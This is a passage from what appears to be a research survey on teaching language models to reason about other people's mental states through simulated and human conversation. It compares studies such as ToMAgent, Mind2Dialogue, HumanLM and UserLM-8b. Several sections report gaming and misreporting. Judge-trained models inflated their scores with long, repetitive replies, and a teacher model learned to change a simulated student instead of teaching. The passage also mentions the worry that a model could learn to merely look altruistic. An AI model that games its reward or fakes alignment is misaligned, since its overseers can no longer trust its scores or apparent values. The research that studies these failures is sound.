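The simplest alternative to ToMAgent is to ask an untrained model to write down the mental states before it speaks. Hwang and colleagues tested this on SOTOPIA's hard scenarios, with copies of the same model playing both characters and GPT-5-mini as the judge. The scores below are averages over three of SOTOPIA's seven criteria (goal completion, relationship and knowledge), so they are not comparable with its overall score.

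| Version | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.11 | 3.35 | 2.58 |
| Untrained, but prompted to write mental states | 3.45 | 4.18 | 3.15 |
| Trained on remarks only | 3.52 | 3.83 | 3.13 |
| Trained on mental states only | 3.73 | 4.34 | 3.48 |
| Trained on both (ToMAgent) | 4.00 | 4.48 | 4.10 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, prompting alone accounts for 0.83 of the 1.13-point gain, or nearly three quarters. It even beats training on successful remarks without any mental states. This fits Gu and colleagues' finding that models have abilities they don't use until prompted. It is good evidence that writing about the other person helps, but weaker evidence that the mental states have to be in the training data. The same prompt raised GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model, from 3.80 to 4.46, almost exactly the trained Qwen's score.

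Training matters more for the other two models, where prompting accounts for less than two fifths of the gain. Training also seems to help in long conversations. When the researchers raised the limit on turns, the prompted model's goal score started to fall after 15 turns, while ToMAgent's kept rising up to 20 turns. The untrained model without the prompt got worse as conversations got longer, probably because it repeated the same argument.

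For Qwen2.5-7B, the evidence for training on both parts is weak. The lead over training on mental states alone comes entirely from the knowledge criterion, which varied by about 0.29 between runs. Goal completion was practically the same (6.32 against 6.30). Averaged across four judge models, training on mental states alone scored slightly higher than training on both parts (4.28 against 4.19), and prompting alone scored 4.06. One of the four judges, a Gemini model, scored prompting above training on both parts. But for Llama, all four judges gave training on both parts the higher score, and the average rose from 2.86 with prompting to 3.77.

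No people scored these conversations, but three human evaluators read 25 of GPT-5-mini's explanations for its scores. By majority vote, they accepted 84% of the explanations for goal completion and nearly all for the other two criteria. Accepting a judge's reasoning is a weaker check than independently giving the same score.

Hwang and colleagues also paired the trained Qwen2.5-7B with untrained partners of four sizes and compared it with the prompted version. Both columns show goal completion on the hard scenarios:

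| Size of partner | Agent's own score: prompted, trained | Mean of both characters: prompted, trained |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 3.84, 4.39 | 4.94, 5.23 |
| 7 billion | 4.35, 4.34 | 5.27, 5.41 |
| 14 billion | 4.12, 4.27 | 5.72, 5.75 |
| 32 billion | 3.77, 4.14 | 5.83, 5.86 |

They conclude that the trained agent helps its partner as well as itself. But with the largest partner, the agent gained 0.37 points while the mean rose by only 0.03, so the partner must have lost about 0.3. With the partner of equal size, the agent gained nothing and the partner gained about 0.3. The two improvements of 0.03 are also much smaller than the 0.13 variation between runs. In every pairing the partner finished well ahead of the agent, even though the characters swapped roles. An agent that spells out the other side's feelings may concede more, but the prompted version shows the same gap, so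 the training didn't cause the gap.

One of the published examples suggests how this could happen. A playwright wants a fair price for the rights to a play, and a friend who owns a production company has a limited budget. The untrained models haggle between $40,000 and $50,000 without closing a deal. The ToMAgent playwright writes that the friend, who has just mentioned the budget, values the play but is worried about money. The playwright then proposes a few community showings, and the friend agrees enthusiastically. This conversation is friendlier, but nobody names a price for the rights.

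The trained model's statements about mental states also concern the other character more often (82.4%, up from 77.7% with prompting). Hwang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model infers other people's states better, but it shows only that the model infers them more often.

### Checking a guess against the next reply

A model can check its guess about the partner's mental state without seeing that state, by testing whether the guess predicts what the partner does next. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried this in *ToM-agent* with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using prompting alone. Their system is separate from the similarly named ToMAgent.

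The agent keeps three guesses about the partner's beliefs, desires and intentions, each with a level of confidence. It uses the most confident guess to predict the partner's next reply, then rates how similar the real reply is to the prediction, from 0 to 1. Next, the agent performs what the researchers call counterfactual reflection. It supposes that its guess was wrong, works out what reply it would have expected, and compares that with the real reply. It uses this comparison to decide whether to keep or revise the guess. For example, a sharer who thinks the friend only dislikes lying close should expect the friend to welcome spreading the blanket over two sleeping bags. If the friend turns that down as well, the sharer should start to suspect that the discomfort was an excuse.

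When the agent had to comfort someone, GPT-4's success rate within ten turns rose from 43% without tracking of mental states to 55% with counterfactual reflection. In persuasion it rose from 45% to 55%. However, a conversation counted as a success when the simulated partner decided that the agent had understood it. Yang and colleagues had people check those decisions, which had a precision of 0.26 to 0.38 in the persuasion conversations, depending on whether the question was about beliefs, desires or intentions. The partner's decisions therefore appear to be weak evidence that the agent understood it.

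The more direct measurements, in which people compared the agent's final guesses with the partner's initial mental states, gave mixed results. GPT-4's precision in guessing beliefs rose from 0.33 to 0.55 in persuasion, but its precision in guessing intentions fell from 0.41 to 0.33 when the agent was comforting someone. The idea still seems worth using in training. ToMAgent could keep the accounts that predicted the partner's next reply, and not just those that preceded a good outcome.

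### Recording the thought behind each remark

In *ToMATO*, Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2025) have the characters report their own thoughts. Two copies of Llama-3-70B act out 160 SOTOPIA scenarios, each with five pairs of characters who differ in personality. Before each remark, the program starts a bracketed sentence, such as "(I feel" or "(I think that he/she feels", and the model completes it before speaking. The program removes the bracketed thought before the partner sees the remark. Neither character can see the other's goal or personality.

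In the blanket scene, the keeper might write the thought "I feel embarrassed about lying that close" and then say that it would be uncomfortable. The sharer might write the thought "I think that he feels annoyed with me" and give up. These thoughts show that the keeper's discomfort was real and that the sharer misread it, which an ordinary transcript would not record. The scene is therefore an example of a false belief about an emotion. Older tests mostly cover false beliefs about where an object is or what somebody thinks. Shinoda and colleagues cover beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge, and identify false beliefs by comparing one character's thought with the other's guess about it.

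The thoughts then become the correct answers to about 5,400 multiple-choice questions on 753 conversations. Each question's three wrong options are thoughts the same character had at other points in the conversation, so a model has to identify what the character was thinking at that moment and can't just choose whatever sounds most like the character.

On questions about beliefs, GPT-4o mini got 76.3% right when asked what a character thought, 65.2% when asked what one character believed the other was thinking, and 60.2% when that belief was wrong. People got 87.5%, 87.5% and 84.4%. On false beliefs about intentions, the model got 47.4% and people got 78.1%. Choosing the option that shares the most words with the conversation gets around 40% on the belief questions, compared with 25% for random guessing, so some of the models' success may come from shallow matching. People missed about a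 fifth of the questions on false beliefs about intentions, so the conversation probably doesn't always show what a character is thinking, and a model can't learn to infer thoughts that the text gives no evidence for.

ToMATO is mainly a test, but Shinoda and colleagues also fine-tuned on questions from separately generated conversations. Such questions teach a model to say what somebody feels but don't show it what to say to that person next.

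### An assistant that can see the state

Mind2Dialogue (September 2026) uses the hidden state to produce that next reply. Wang and colleagues simulate a person talking to an assistant, so nobody is competing for a blanket. The person has a fixed persona, p, and a state, s, that changes as the conversation goes on. Each turn t has three steps:

1. The simulator updates the state from the persona, the previous state and the conversation so far.
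2. The simulated user writes a message that fits the persona and the new state.
3. An assistant called the Oracle reads the persona, the state and the message, and writes a reply.

The state is a structured written record with three parts. The first tracks the conversation, including unresolved goals and how much the user trusts the assistant. The second holds things that change slowly, such as values, background constraints and long-term goals. The third holds passing moods and concerns. The Oracle's reply goes into the next update to the state, so a reply that misses the point can lower the user's trust and change what the user says afterwards.

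The situations range from homework help and recipes to grief and career changes. A separate controller varies what the user does from turn to turn, so the user might ask for a fact in one message and an explanation or a draft in the next. The Oracle is instructed to consider the user's long-term goals and to be helpful without merely catering to preferences. GPT-4o-mini plays both the user and the Oracle.

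The state document appears to keep the simulated users in character. Judge models rated how specific the users' messages were to their persona, on a scale from 1 to 5. With the full simulator, the rating rose from 3.32 at the start to 3.40 at turn 20. Without the state document and the controller, it fell from 3.31 to 3.20. These differences are small, but the difference in how deeply the conversations explored a topic was larger (3.72 against 2.72).

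Supervised fine-tuning teaches the student models to produce the Oracle's reply from the persona and the visible conversation. They never see the changing state, in training or in use. This is a form of distillation, which means training one model to reproduce another's output. The state is privileged because only the teacher, the Oracle, has it.

### Why the student learns an average

If the student can't see the state, it can't simply copy a teacher whose replies depend on it. What it can learn follows from a short formula. Let x be everything the student sees and y the reply. Averaged over the training data, the chance of a given reply to x is

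q̄(y | x) = Σₛ q(s | x) · q(y | x, s)

Here q(s | x) is the share of cases with visible text x in which the hidden state was s, and q(y | x, s) is the probability that the Oracle gives reply y in that state. Fine-tuning penalises the student for any departure from this average, so matching it gives the lowest loss.

Suppose the sharer is the student, and the friend has said that lying close would be uncomfortable. Out of 100 simulated scenes with exactly that text, the discomfort is real in 70 and an excuse in 30. The informed teacher suggests spreading the blanket over two sleeping bags when the discomfort is real, and taking turns when it is an excuse. The student gets the same text every time, so it learns to make the first suggestion 70% of the time and the second 30%.

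Suppose that in some scenes the friend also edges away while speaking, and that the discomfort is real in 95% of those scenes. The student can learn this pattern and adjust its replies. With this method, then, a student learns to notice hints in the visible text and respond as an informed person would, but it learns nothing about a state that leaves no trace in the text.

The Oracle speaks confidently because it knows the answer, and the student learns to speak the same way when it is only guessing. In an ambiguous case, a sensible friend would ask whether the closeness is really the problem. The Oracle has little reason to ask, so its replies probably contain few good examples of asking. Wang and colleagues don't test this drawback, but they do list methods for drawing out real users' intentions as future work.

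### Better at following preferences, less consistently better at beliefs

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on 8,244 examples. Of these, 3,312 were conversations and 4,932 were questions generated from the simulated conversations and their saved states, about what the user had said or would prefer. The tests contained none of this material. PrefEval checks whether a model respects preferences that came up earlier in a conversation, and PersonaMem whether it remembers and adapts to a user. ToMi consists of stories like the one about Sally and Anne. BigToM asks what a character believes or will do, and a model scores only if it answers correctly both when the character has seen the crucial event and when the character has missed it. All figures are percentages, before and after training:

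| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrefEval, written replies | 23.4 → 56.8 | 24.5 → 65.4 | 52.5 → 79.1 |
| PersonaMem-v1, multiple choice | 49.9 → 56.4 | 42.1 → 48.4 | 37.2 → 42.8 |
| PersonaMem-v2, multiple choice | 32.0 → 42.0 | 23.9 → 37.5 | 30.1 → 40.3 |
| ToMi | 80.5 → 82.3 | 63.6 → 70.6 | 78.1 → 80.3 |
| BigToM, beliefs | 31.0 → 44.0 | 18.5 → 43.3 | 30.2 → 22.0 |
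| BigToM, actions | 23.5 → 31.0 | 39.5 → 57.3 | 59.2 → 52.2 |

All three models improved greatly at following preferences, with gains between 26.6 and 40.9 points. GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the training replies, scored only 21.1 on the same test, so the models didn't just copy its normal behavior. They still scored below GPT-5-mini, which reached 90.8. The PersonaMem results need more caution because, as Wang and colleagues point out, 2,052 of the training questions used the same four-option format.

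The experiments don't establish that the privileged state caused the students' lead over their teacher. The Oracle also had the persona and explicit instructions to tailor its replies, and the students saw the persona during training. They may have learned mainly to use what they know about a user. The obvious control would be a student trained on replies from an assistant with the same persona and instructions but no access to the state. Wang and colleagues report no such student, so it is unknown how much the state itself contributed.

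The effect on reasoning about beliefs depends on the model. Qwen and Llama improved on all three measures. With Qwen, the training beat two specialised belief-reasoning methods on BigToM but did worse than both on ToMi. OLMo lost 8.2 points on BigToM's belief questions and 7.0 on its action questions, even as it became much better at following preferences. Wang and colleagues say that differences in earlier training, optimisation or sensitivity to the test could explain this, but that they can't distinguish between these explanations from their experiments. OLMo's results at least show that a model can get better at following people's stated preferences while getting worse at working out what somebody knows.

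### What the conversations contributed

The training data combined conversations with questions, so the gains don't necessarily come from conversation. Wang and colleagues separated the two for Llama:

| Training data | Examples | Average of the three belief scores | PrefEval, written replies | PersonaMem-v2, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40.5 | 24.5 | 23.9 |
| Conversations only | 3,312 | 46.3 | 66.0 | 24.8 |
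| Questions only | 4,932 | 52.3 | 22.7 | 38.6 |
| Both | 8,244 | 57.1 | 65.4 | 37.5 |

The improvement in written replies came entirely from the conversations. Training on conversations alone raised Llama's score from 24.5 to 66.0, while training on questions alone lowered it slightly. Results on multiple-choice questions about users showed the opposite pattern. Each kind of data mostly improved performance on tasks similar to it.

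The belief tests are especially informative because neither kind of training data contains stories like theirs. Training on questions raised the average score on these tests by 11.8 points, while training on conversations raised it by 5.8. The conversations therefore helped a model reason about who knows what, but only about half as much as the questions. Part of the larger gain may come from practice at answering questions, because the belief tests also consist of questions.

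The rows are hard to compare because they differ in the amount of data as well as its type. Adding conversations to the questions raised the belief average by 4.8 points, but it also added 3,312 examples. Wang and colleagues also trained Llama on fractions of the full mixture, which helps separate the two effects. Half of the mixture, about 4,120 examples, is less data than the questions alone, but it produced a belief average of 55.0, compared with 52.3 for the questions. A quarter, about 2,060 examples, produced 52.2. If the fractions kept roughly the same blend, the conversations add something that more questions would not. However, this result comes from a single model, and the difference is under three points.

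"Conversation" also means something narrower here than in OMAR or SOTOPIA-π. The student imitates one reply at a time from conversations that a different model has already finished, so it never trains on a user's reactions to its own mistakes. The questions also depended on simulation, because the program generated them from the same conversations and saved states. Nobody has tested whether questions written directly from a persona, without a conversation, would have worked as well.

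### The objection that the state is an invention

In Mind2Dialogue, GPT-4o-mini generates a grieving person's feelings, that person's words, and the reply. If its portrayal of grief is mistaken or stereotyped, all three will share the error and still be consistent with each other. A student model trained on this data learns how GPT-4o-mini's characters reveal their feelings, which may differ from how real people reveal or hide theirs.

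Wang and colleagues answer that the state is only a control variable, used so that the user's behaviour and the assistant's reply both depend on it. A teacher that reads the state from the record cannot put wrong guesses about it into the training data, because the record is correct by definition within the simulation. The gains on tests that other researchers wrote also suggest that what the students learned is useful outside the simulation.

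This is a good answer to the worry about mislabelled examples, but it doesn't address the worry about realism, which is whether real people in a given state say the kinds of things that simulated people in that state say. The human audit doesn't settle that either. Annotators accepted 98% of 1,240 sampled conversations, but those had already passed six automatic checks, and the annotators judged consistency and relevance, which an unrealistic conversation could also have. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tried another model as the simulator or another design for the state, and that the corpus may inherit GPT-4o-mini's errors.

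Real mental states are hard to collect, however. Shinoda and colleagues chose simulated thoughts partly because asking people to report their own is expensive and intrusive, and because people often report them inaccurately. A camper asked the next morning why they kept the blanket may give a reason they didn't have at the time. So the alternative to an invented state is a self-report, which would have its own errors, though they would at least be errors made by people.

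Evidence from real use would help most. The tests of Mind2Dialogue measure personalised replies and reasoning about beliefs separately, and none shows whether a student model can do both in one conversation, let alone with a real person whose mental state has not been written out in advance. Wang and colleagues call for long-term studies with consenting users before anyone draws conclusions about the benefit to real people.

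## The view that only real human speech can anchor the training

A model that practises with other models learns how models talk. If a simulated friend gives up half the blanket whenever a camper asks politely, the model playing the camper learns that politeness is enough, but a real friend may be harder to persuade. Reward hacking, where the model exploits flaws in the reward, adds to the problem. Recording the friend's mental state doesn't solve the problem if a language model made up the record. Supporters of human data therefore want the training signal to come from what people actually said.

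Proponents of this view also argue that if learning to predict human text already teaches a model something about people, training it directly to predict people's next remarks should teach it more, without anyone having to define a good conversation first. Gandhi and colleagues tested this argument in January 2026.

### Two ways to reward a prediction

They trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on DailyDialog, a collection of about 13,000 short two-person conversations about work, school, leisure and the like. Cutting the training conversations after every turn gave 76,052 examples, each with a context and the remark that followed it. (These are not recordings. People wrote the dialogues to resemble everyday talk, so "real human speech" is a slightly generous description.)

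The researchers compared two rewards. For the judge reward, the model writes 16 possible replies to each context, and a judge model compares each one with the real reply. A reply gets up to one point for having the same meaning and up to one for including all the same information. This judging is easier than the judging in SOTOPIA because the judge model is given the real reply. The likelihood reward increases with the probability the model gives to the real reply.

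They tried both rewards with and without letting the model reason in writing before it replies. Without reasoning, training with the likelihood reward is just supervised fine-tuning on human replies. With reasoning, it is less simple because DailyDialog contains remarks but no reasoning to imitate.

### Rewarding a thought for what it predicts

Let x be the conversation so far, y the real reply and z a thought that the model writes after reading x. The model's overall chance of producing the real reply is an average over all the thoughts it might have:

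p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The thought is a latent variable, meaning one that the data don't contain. Maximising this average directly makes training unstable, so Gandhi and colleagues maximise something that can never exceed its logarithm. The logarithm of an average is always at least as large as the average of the logarithms, a fact known as Jensen's inequality, so

log p(y | x) ≥ the average over z of log p(y | x, z)

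Training raises the right-hand side, which sets a floor under the left.

Suppose the keeper of the blanket really said "I'd rather not lie that close", and the model has two equally likely thoughts about the keeper. After the thought "he finds closeness awkward", it gives the real reply a probability of 0.4. After "he is angry with me", it gives 0.1. The average probability is 0.25, and its logarithm is −1.39. The average of the separate logarithms, −0.92 and −2.30, is −1.61, which is lower, as expected.

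Each training step then does two things:

- It makes the real reply more likely after every thought that the model wrote, as in ordinary fine-tuning.
- It makes a thought more likely if the real reply got a higher log-probability after it than after the average thought. The thought about awkwardness is 0.69 above the average and the thought about anger 0.69 below, so the model will think of awkwardness more often and of anger less.

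In the experiment, the model wrote 16 thoughts for each context without seeing the real reply. The method resembles the check in ToM-agent, which compares a guess about the partner with the partner's next remark. Here, however, the remark comes from a person, and the comparison changes the model's weights. The objective does not require a thought to be about the other person. A thought about how conversations in shops usually end would earn the same reward if it predicted the reply equally well.

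### Judge scores rose while predictions got worse

Gandhi and colleagues measured the log-probability that each model gave to real replies it had not trained on. They also had two people compare each model's replies with the real ones:

| Training | Mean log-probability of the real reply | Win rate against the real reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.50% |
| Fine-tuning on human replies | −1.72 | 47.25% |
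| Judge reward, no reasoning | −4.4 | No wins |
| Judge reward, with reasoning | −10.2 | No wins |
| Likelihood reward, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

Values closer to zero are better. If these are averages per token, as seems likely, the best model gave each token of a real reply a typical probability of about 29%. That probability was 18% after plain fine-tuning, 3% without training and about 0.004% after judge training with reasoning.

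The judge's scores rose throughout, reaching about 1.4 out of 2 without reasoning and 1.8 with it. Reasoning therefore raised the judge's scores, but it made the model much worse at predicting people. The judge-trained models wrote very long replies, repeated what the other speaker had just said, and sometimes listed several possible replies in parentheses. When the researchers added filters and a reward based on length, the models learned other ways to inflate their scores.

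The likelihood comparison is somewhat unfair to the judge-trained models. Reinforcement learning concentrates a model's probability on the few replies that score best, which leaves a low probability for other excellent replies. This might explain part of the fall from −3.56 to −4.4, but it can't explain why the people never preferred a judge-trained model's reply.

The human comparison was small, with two annotators and 100 conversations per model. The annotators saw the model's reply and the real one in random order without labels and chose the more appropriate one, so 50% means the model's replies seemed as good as the real ones. The reasoning model beat plain fine-tuning by 2.5 points, or about five judgments out of 200, which could easily be chance. Its 13-point lead over the untrained model is more convincing. The human ratings support training on human replies, but only the log-probabilities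 show a benefit from reasoning.

The examples don't settle the question either. When a sick child talks to its mother, the fine-tuned model has the mother say "Maybe you should go to the doctor", while the reasoning model has her offer to call the doctor and stay at home. The second reply seems to show a better grasp of what a mother would want. But when somebody's cat has run away, the reasoning model says it is sorry and adds that it has a cat too, who is very cute. Gandhi and colleagues count this as empathy, though the missing cat's owner might not find it empathetic.

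### How much depends on a weak judge

The judge was Qwen-2.5-3B, the same model being trained. Gandhi and colleagues report that the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model that was too expensive to use for training. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can learn to fool a judge of its own size, but not that judge rewards always fail.

A better judge does not necessarily fix the problem either, since OMAR's training ran into reward hacking with GPT-5 as the judge. A strong judge may still disagree with people about what matters most here. On 50 replies that people had rated, Claude Opus 4.5's scores correlated with theirs at above 0.5 for meaning and completeness, but at only 0.34 for whether a reply matched the real speaker's intention. The researchers therefore left intention out of the reward, although it is the criterion closest to perspective-taking.

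### The opposite result on imitation

In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) also start from real replies, but they think copying the wording is a mistake. Someone who dislikes a policy might write "bad idea" one day and "not a good start" the next. A model that has to reproduce the exact words may learn which emojis the person uses without learning their opinion.

HumanLM trains Qwen3-8B to write short statements about the person's state of mind along six dimensions: belief, goal, emotion, value, stance and communication style. GPT-5-mini scores how well each statement fits what the person actually wrote. It scores candidates in batches so that it can compare them, because when it scores them one at a time it may give full marks to both a vague statement and a precise one. The model also earns a reward for its full replies, which it writes after reasoning about these states.

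For the test, Wu and colleagues collected 216,000 replies by 26,000 people, including comments on news videos, book reviews, emails and opinions on strangers' personal problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored how far each simulated reply matched the key points of the real one:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 9.5 |
| Fine-tuning on human replies | 6.5 |
| Judge reward for replies only | 10.3 |
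| HumanLM | 13.2 |

Fine-tuning on human replies made the model worse, the reverse of what Gandhi and colleagues found. The fine-tuned models got the tone right, but their replies were too long and often took the opposite side from the real person.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because each team's favoured method did best on the kind of measure it was trained to improve. The data also differ, since many everyday remarks are fairly predictable, while a stranger's verdict on a family quarrel could favour either side. A model can imitate the style of such verdicts and still pick the wrong one.

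Human ratings could have decided between them, but none of the rated models had been fine-tuned on human replies. Wu and colleagues had 111 people write their own response to a Reddit post and then rate three simulated versions for similarity. HumanLM came closest for 41.4% of them. The other two models also used reasoning. The untrained one came closest for 30.6%, and the one trained with a judge reward for replies only came closest for 27.9%. The ratings partly support the distrust of judges, because the judge had scored the reply-only model above the untrained one on posts of this kind (23.8 against 20.4), but the participants saw no such improvement.

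### Assistants make poor users

Human text can also improve the simulated partner. Most simulated partners are assistant models prompted to play someone else, and their training tends to keep them helpful, patient and clear even in that role.

In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (April 2026) tested what such models write in the user's place when nobody gives them a role to play. After a model answered a question, the program opened a user turn and let the same model continue. A judge model then assessed whether the result was a plausible reaction to the answer. They tested eleven open models, eight of them from the Qwen3.5 family. Within that family, accuracy on school mathematics problems rose with model size from 41.6% to 96.8%, but the share of plausible user turns stayed at or below 1% when the model always chose its most likely next token.

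The models failed in different ways. Qwen3.5 mostly repeated the original question, OpenAI's gpt-oss models repeated the assistant's answer, and GLM-4.7 often kept planning as if it were still the assistant. With more random sampling, one Qwen model reached 22% on the mathematics problems, so the ability seems to be present but unlikely to appear. GLM-4.7 rose from 1% to 55% when the end of the assistant's answer was cut off, which gives a user something obvious to complain about.

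This test measures a model's habits more than its understanding. Training only on the assistant's side of conversations does not reward good user turns, and a prompt that describes a character might produce much better ones. Still, Shekkizhar and colleagues found that training can change the habit. They fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model on conversations that rewarded good collaboration, and its rate of plausible user turns rose from 1–2% to 46–48% on two benchmarks, though its mathematics score fell from 62.9% to 40.3%. Reinforcement learning preserved the mathematics score but raised the rate to only about 10%.

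### Training a model to be the user

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained a model from the start to play the user. The model, UserLM-8b, learned from about 344,000 real conversations between people and ChatGPT to produce the person's messages instead of the assistant's replies. It also learned when to end the conversation. GPT-4o summarised in general terms what the person wanted in each conversation, and UserLM-8b receives this summary before it writes, so that researchers can direct it towards a task.

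On conversations from a different collection, UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 7.4, compared with 36.3 for a Llama assistant of the same size. (Perplexity is another way of expressing log-probability, and lower is better.) It also behaved more like a user. In one test, the simulated user asks a quiz question, and the assistant admits it doesn't know and asks for the answer. UserLM-8b stayed in role 94% of the time, while GPT-4o did so only 39% of the time and otherwise tended to answer its own question.

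Being a better assistant did not make a model better at simulating users. GPT-4o beat the smaller GPT-4o-mini on only two of six measures, and training a simulator worked better from a base language model than from one already trained as an assistant. If this holds generally, switching to the newest assistant may not make a simulated partner more realistic.

Naous and colleagues then had GPT-4o help simulated users with 65 mathematics and programming tasks. The GPT-4o assistant scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They attribute the drop to more realistic conditions, but some of it may come from a less reliable user. UserLM-8b passed on less of the necessary information, and it added demands of its own 44% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. No people did these tasks, so it's unclear which score is closer to what the assistant would get with real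 users.

Researchers can also improve a simulated partner without human text. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, worried about simulated patients whose depression lifts after a few kind words. They also describe earlier work that trained teacher models with a simulated student. The student was so easy to talk into a different learning style that the teacher learned to change the student's style instead of teaching.

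Abdulhai and colleagues address this by rewarding the model that plays the patient, student or conversation partner for staying in character. After each remark, a judge model decides whether it fits the written persona. Consistency rose by 58.5% in open conversation, 37.6% for patients and 20.6% for students. But people also change their minds for good reasons, and they acknowledge that their reward may penalize this. For example, a keeper who holds on to the blanket whatever the friend says would score perfectly on consistency, but the friend would learn nothing about persuasion.

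### Measuring the gap between simulated and real users

Two studies from 2026 replaced the simulated user with people and kept the rest of the set-up the same. Both used τ-bench, a test that gives an AI agent customer-service requests and checks whether the agent made the right changes to a database.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on 165 tasks. Its similarity index runs from 0 to 100 and averages six measures: style, how much information the user gives at once, requests for clarification, reactions to errors, how often the agent succeeds, and how the user rates the agent afterwards. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

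Simulated users were too polite and too thorough. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% contained polite phrases, compared with 15% of people's. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. GPT-5.1 also rated the agent as far more human-like than people did, and gave higher ratings for willingness to use it again. A model trained with such partners gets little practice with people who are curt, vague or annoyed.

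Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found the same excessive politeness but a less uniform effect on success. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded with 31% of American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded with 39% of them. Part of this difference may be chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs each, and extreme results tend to be less extreme when repeated. The user was mainly responsible for 62% of the failed conversations with humans and 40% of those with simulated users.

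Simulated results missed the real success rates by an average of 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. This disparity is a problem for simulation, but training on human text carries a similar risk, because a model can only learn how the people in its training data talk.

Zhou and colleagues report more direct evidence against this view. UserLM-8b scored 62.0 on their index and a version of HumanLM trained on opinions scored 46.9, while Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary assistant of similar size given only a prompt, scored 69.5. UserLM-8b sometimes opened by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. The researchers attribute the results to a limited ability to follow complicated role-play instructions. That is plausible, since UserLM-8b had learned from vague summaries and these tasks specify names, order numbers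 and constraints. Training on human data may well make a model talk like the people in that data without making it good at role-play in other scenarios.

Prompting does not easily solve the problem either. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how real users behave, some of its habits became more human, but its overall score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Both studies are limited because their participants played customers from written instructions and had no parcel or flight of their own at stake.

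### What real conversations leave out

Human transcripts don't record what anyone was thinking, so defenders of simulation can reply that the human-data methods also rely on language models to guess it. UserLM used GPT-4o to infer what the people in its training conversations wanted, and HumanLM used GPT-5-mini to judge whether its statements about emotion and belief fitted the real replies. Gandhi and colleagues avoid such guesses only because their method never checks whether a thought is true. They also didn't test whether their models got better at questions about beliefs, so it remains an assumption that learning to predict replies leads to understanding people.

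Training on real people's words also raises privacy objections, which Mind2Dialogue avoids by inventing its users. Wu and colleagues removed identifying details from their public datasets and got explicit consent from the 111 paid participants. But for most of the datasets, they also had a model summarise each person's likely demographics, interests and style from up to 20 earlier replies. People might object to such a profile even if it doesn't name them.

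The most basic objection is that a transcript shows what somebody said, but not what would have helped. If a real camper answered a request for the blanket with an insult, the likelihood reward would teach the model to expect the insult. That would be correct for a model meant to predict campers, but a model meant to help the two of them get through the night should say something else. A transcript contains only one reply, whereas simulation can compare several, as ToMAgent does.

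This objection is strong against using human replies as the only guide for an assistant, but weak against using them to build the simulated partner, which is meant to talk as people do. Naous and colleagues expect better user models of this kind to lead to better assistants. However, they used UserLM-8b only to test an assistant, not to train one, so it is unknown whether practice with a more human partner would make a model better at understanding people.

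## The view that simulated conversation can shape a model's values

Supporters of a fourth view think simulated conversation could make a model care about other people. If a model keeps rehearsing how its actions affect people, it may start to give weight to their interests when it chooses what to do. The earlier views are mostly about skill, which doesn't make a model care about anyone.

Dissatisfaction with rules partly motivates this view. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Pang, Tang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation* that such principles are too rigid for the variety of real requests and too abstract to apply to a particular request. They prefer the sociological idea that people form values by considering everyone an action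 affects.

Hewson (2024), in *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment*, worries that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which turns people's ratings of answers into a reward, teaches a model to behave kindly without teaching it why kindness matters. The kindness may then fail in situations that the ratings didn't cover. In the worst case, a model with a drive for influence learns to look altruistic.

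This complaint is reasonable, but much of it applies to simulation too. A judge model's score also comes from outside and is open to reward hacking. To do better than rules, a simulation has to add something to the training data that rules leave out, such as what happens to the friend afterwards.

### Playing everyone the answer affects

In 2023, Ruibo Liu and colleagues introduced Stable Alignment, which simulates a small society of language-model agents. The agents discuss questions about social values, and the program turns their discussions into training data. The survey *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (2024) divides the method into imitation, self-criticism and realignment. In the blanket scene, a model might copy a fair proposal, explain what is wrong with a selfish one, and rewrite it in response to the complaint.

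According to Pang and colleagues, the guidance in Stable Alignment comes from several models that already have the desired values. Stable Alignment can therefore pass values from one model to another, but it doesn't show that a model can acquire them from the simulated interactions alone.

Their own system, MATRIX, uses a single model that has not yet had such training. Suppose a camper asks an assistant how to get the only blanket by pretending to be ill. The procedure would run like this:

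1. The model writes a first answer, perhaps a helpful list of symptoms to fake.
2. The same model invents a character who will follow the advice, other characters whom it affects, and relevant objects such as the blanket.
3. The first character carries out the advice one action at a time. A "social modulator", again the same model, rejects impossible actions, notes the possible harm in the others, and decides who would notice them. The friend might see the shivering without learning that it is an act.
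4. The characters react until nobody has anything left to do, or until the modulator stops a scene that no longer makes sense.
5. The modulator summarises what happened. The model uses the summary to criticise its first answer and write a better one.
6. The model trains on the requests and revised answers, together with dialogues from the simulations. It can then answer new requests directly, without running a simulation.

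The modulator withholds information so that characters can deceive each other and keep secrets. If every character saw everything, the simulation would leave out the harm that deception does.

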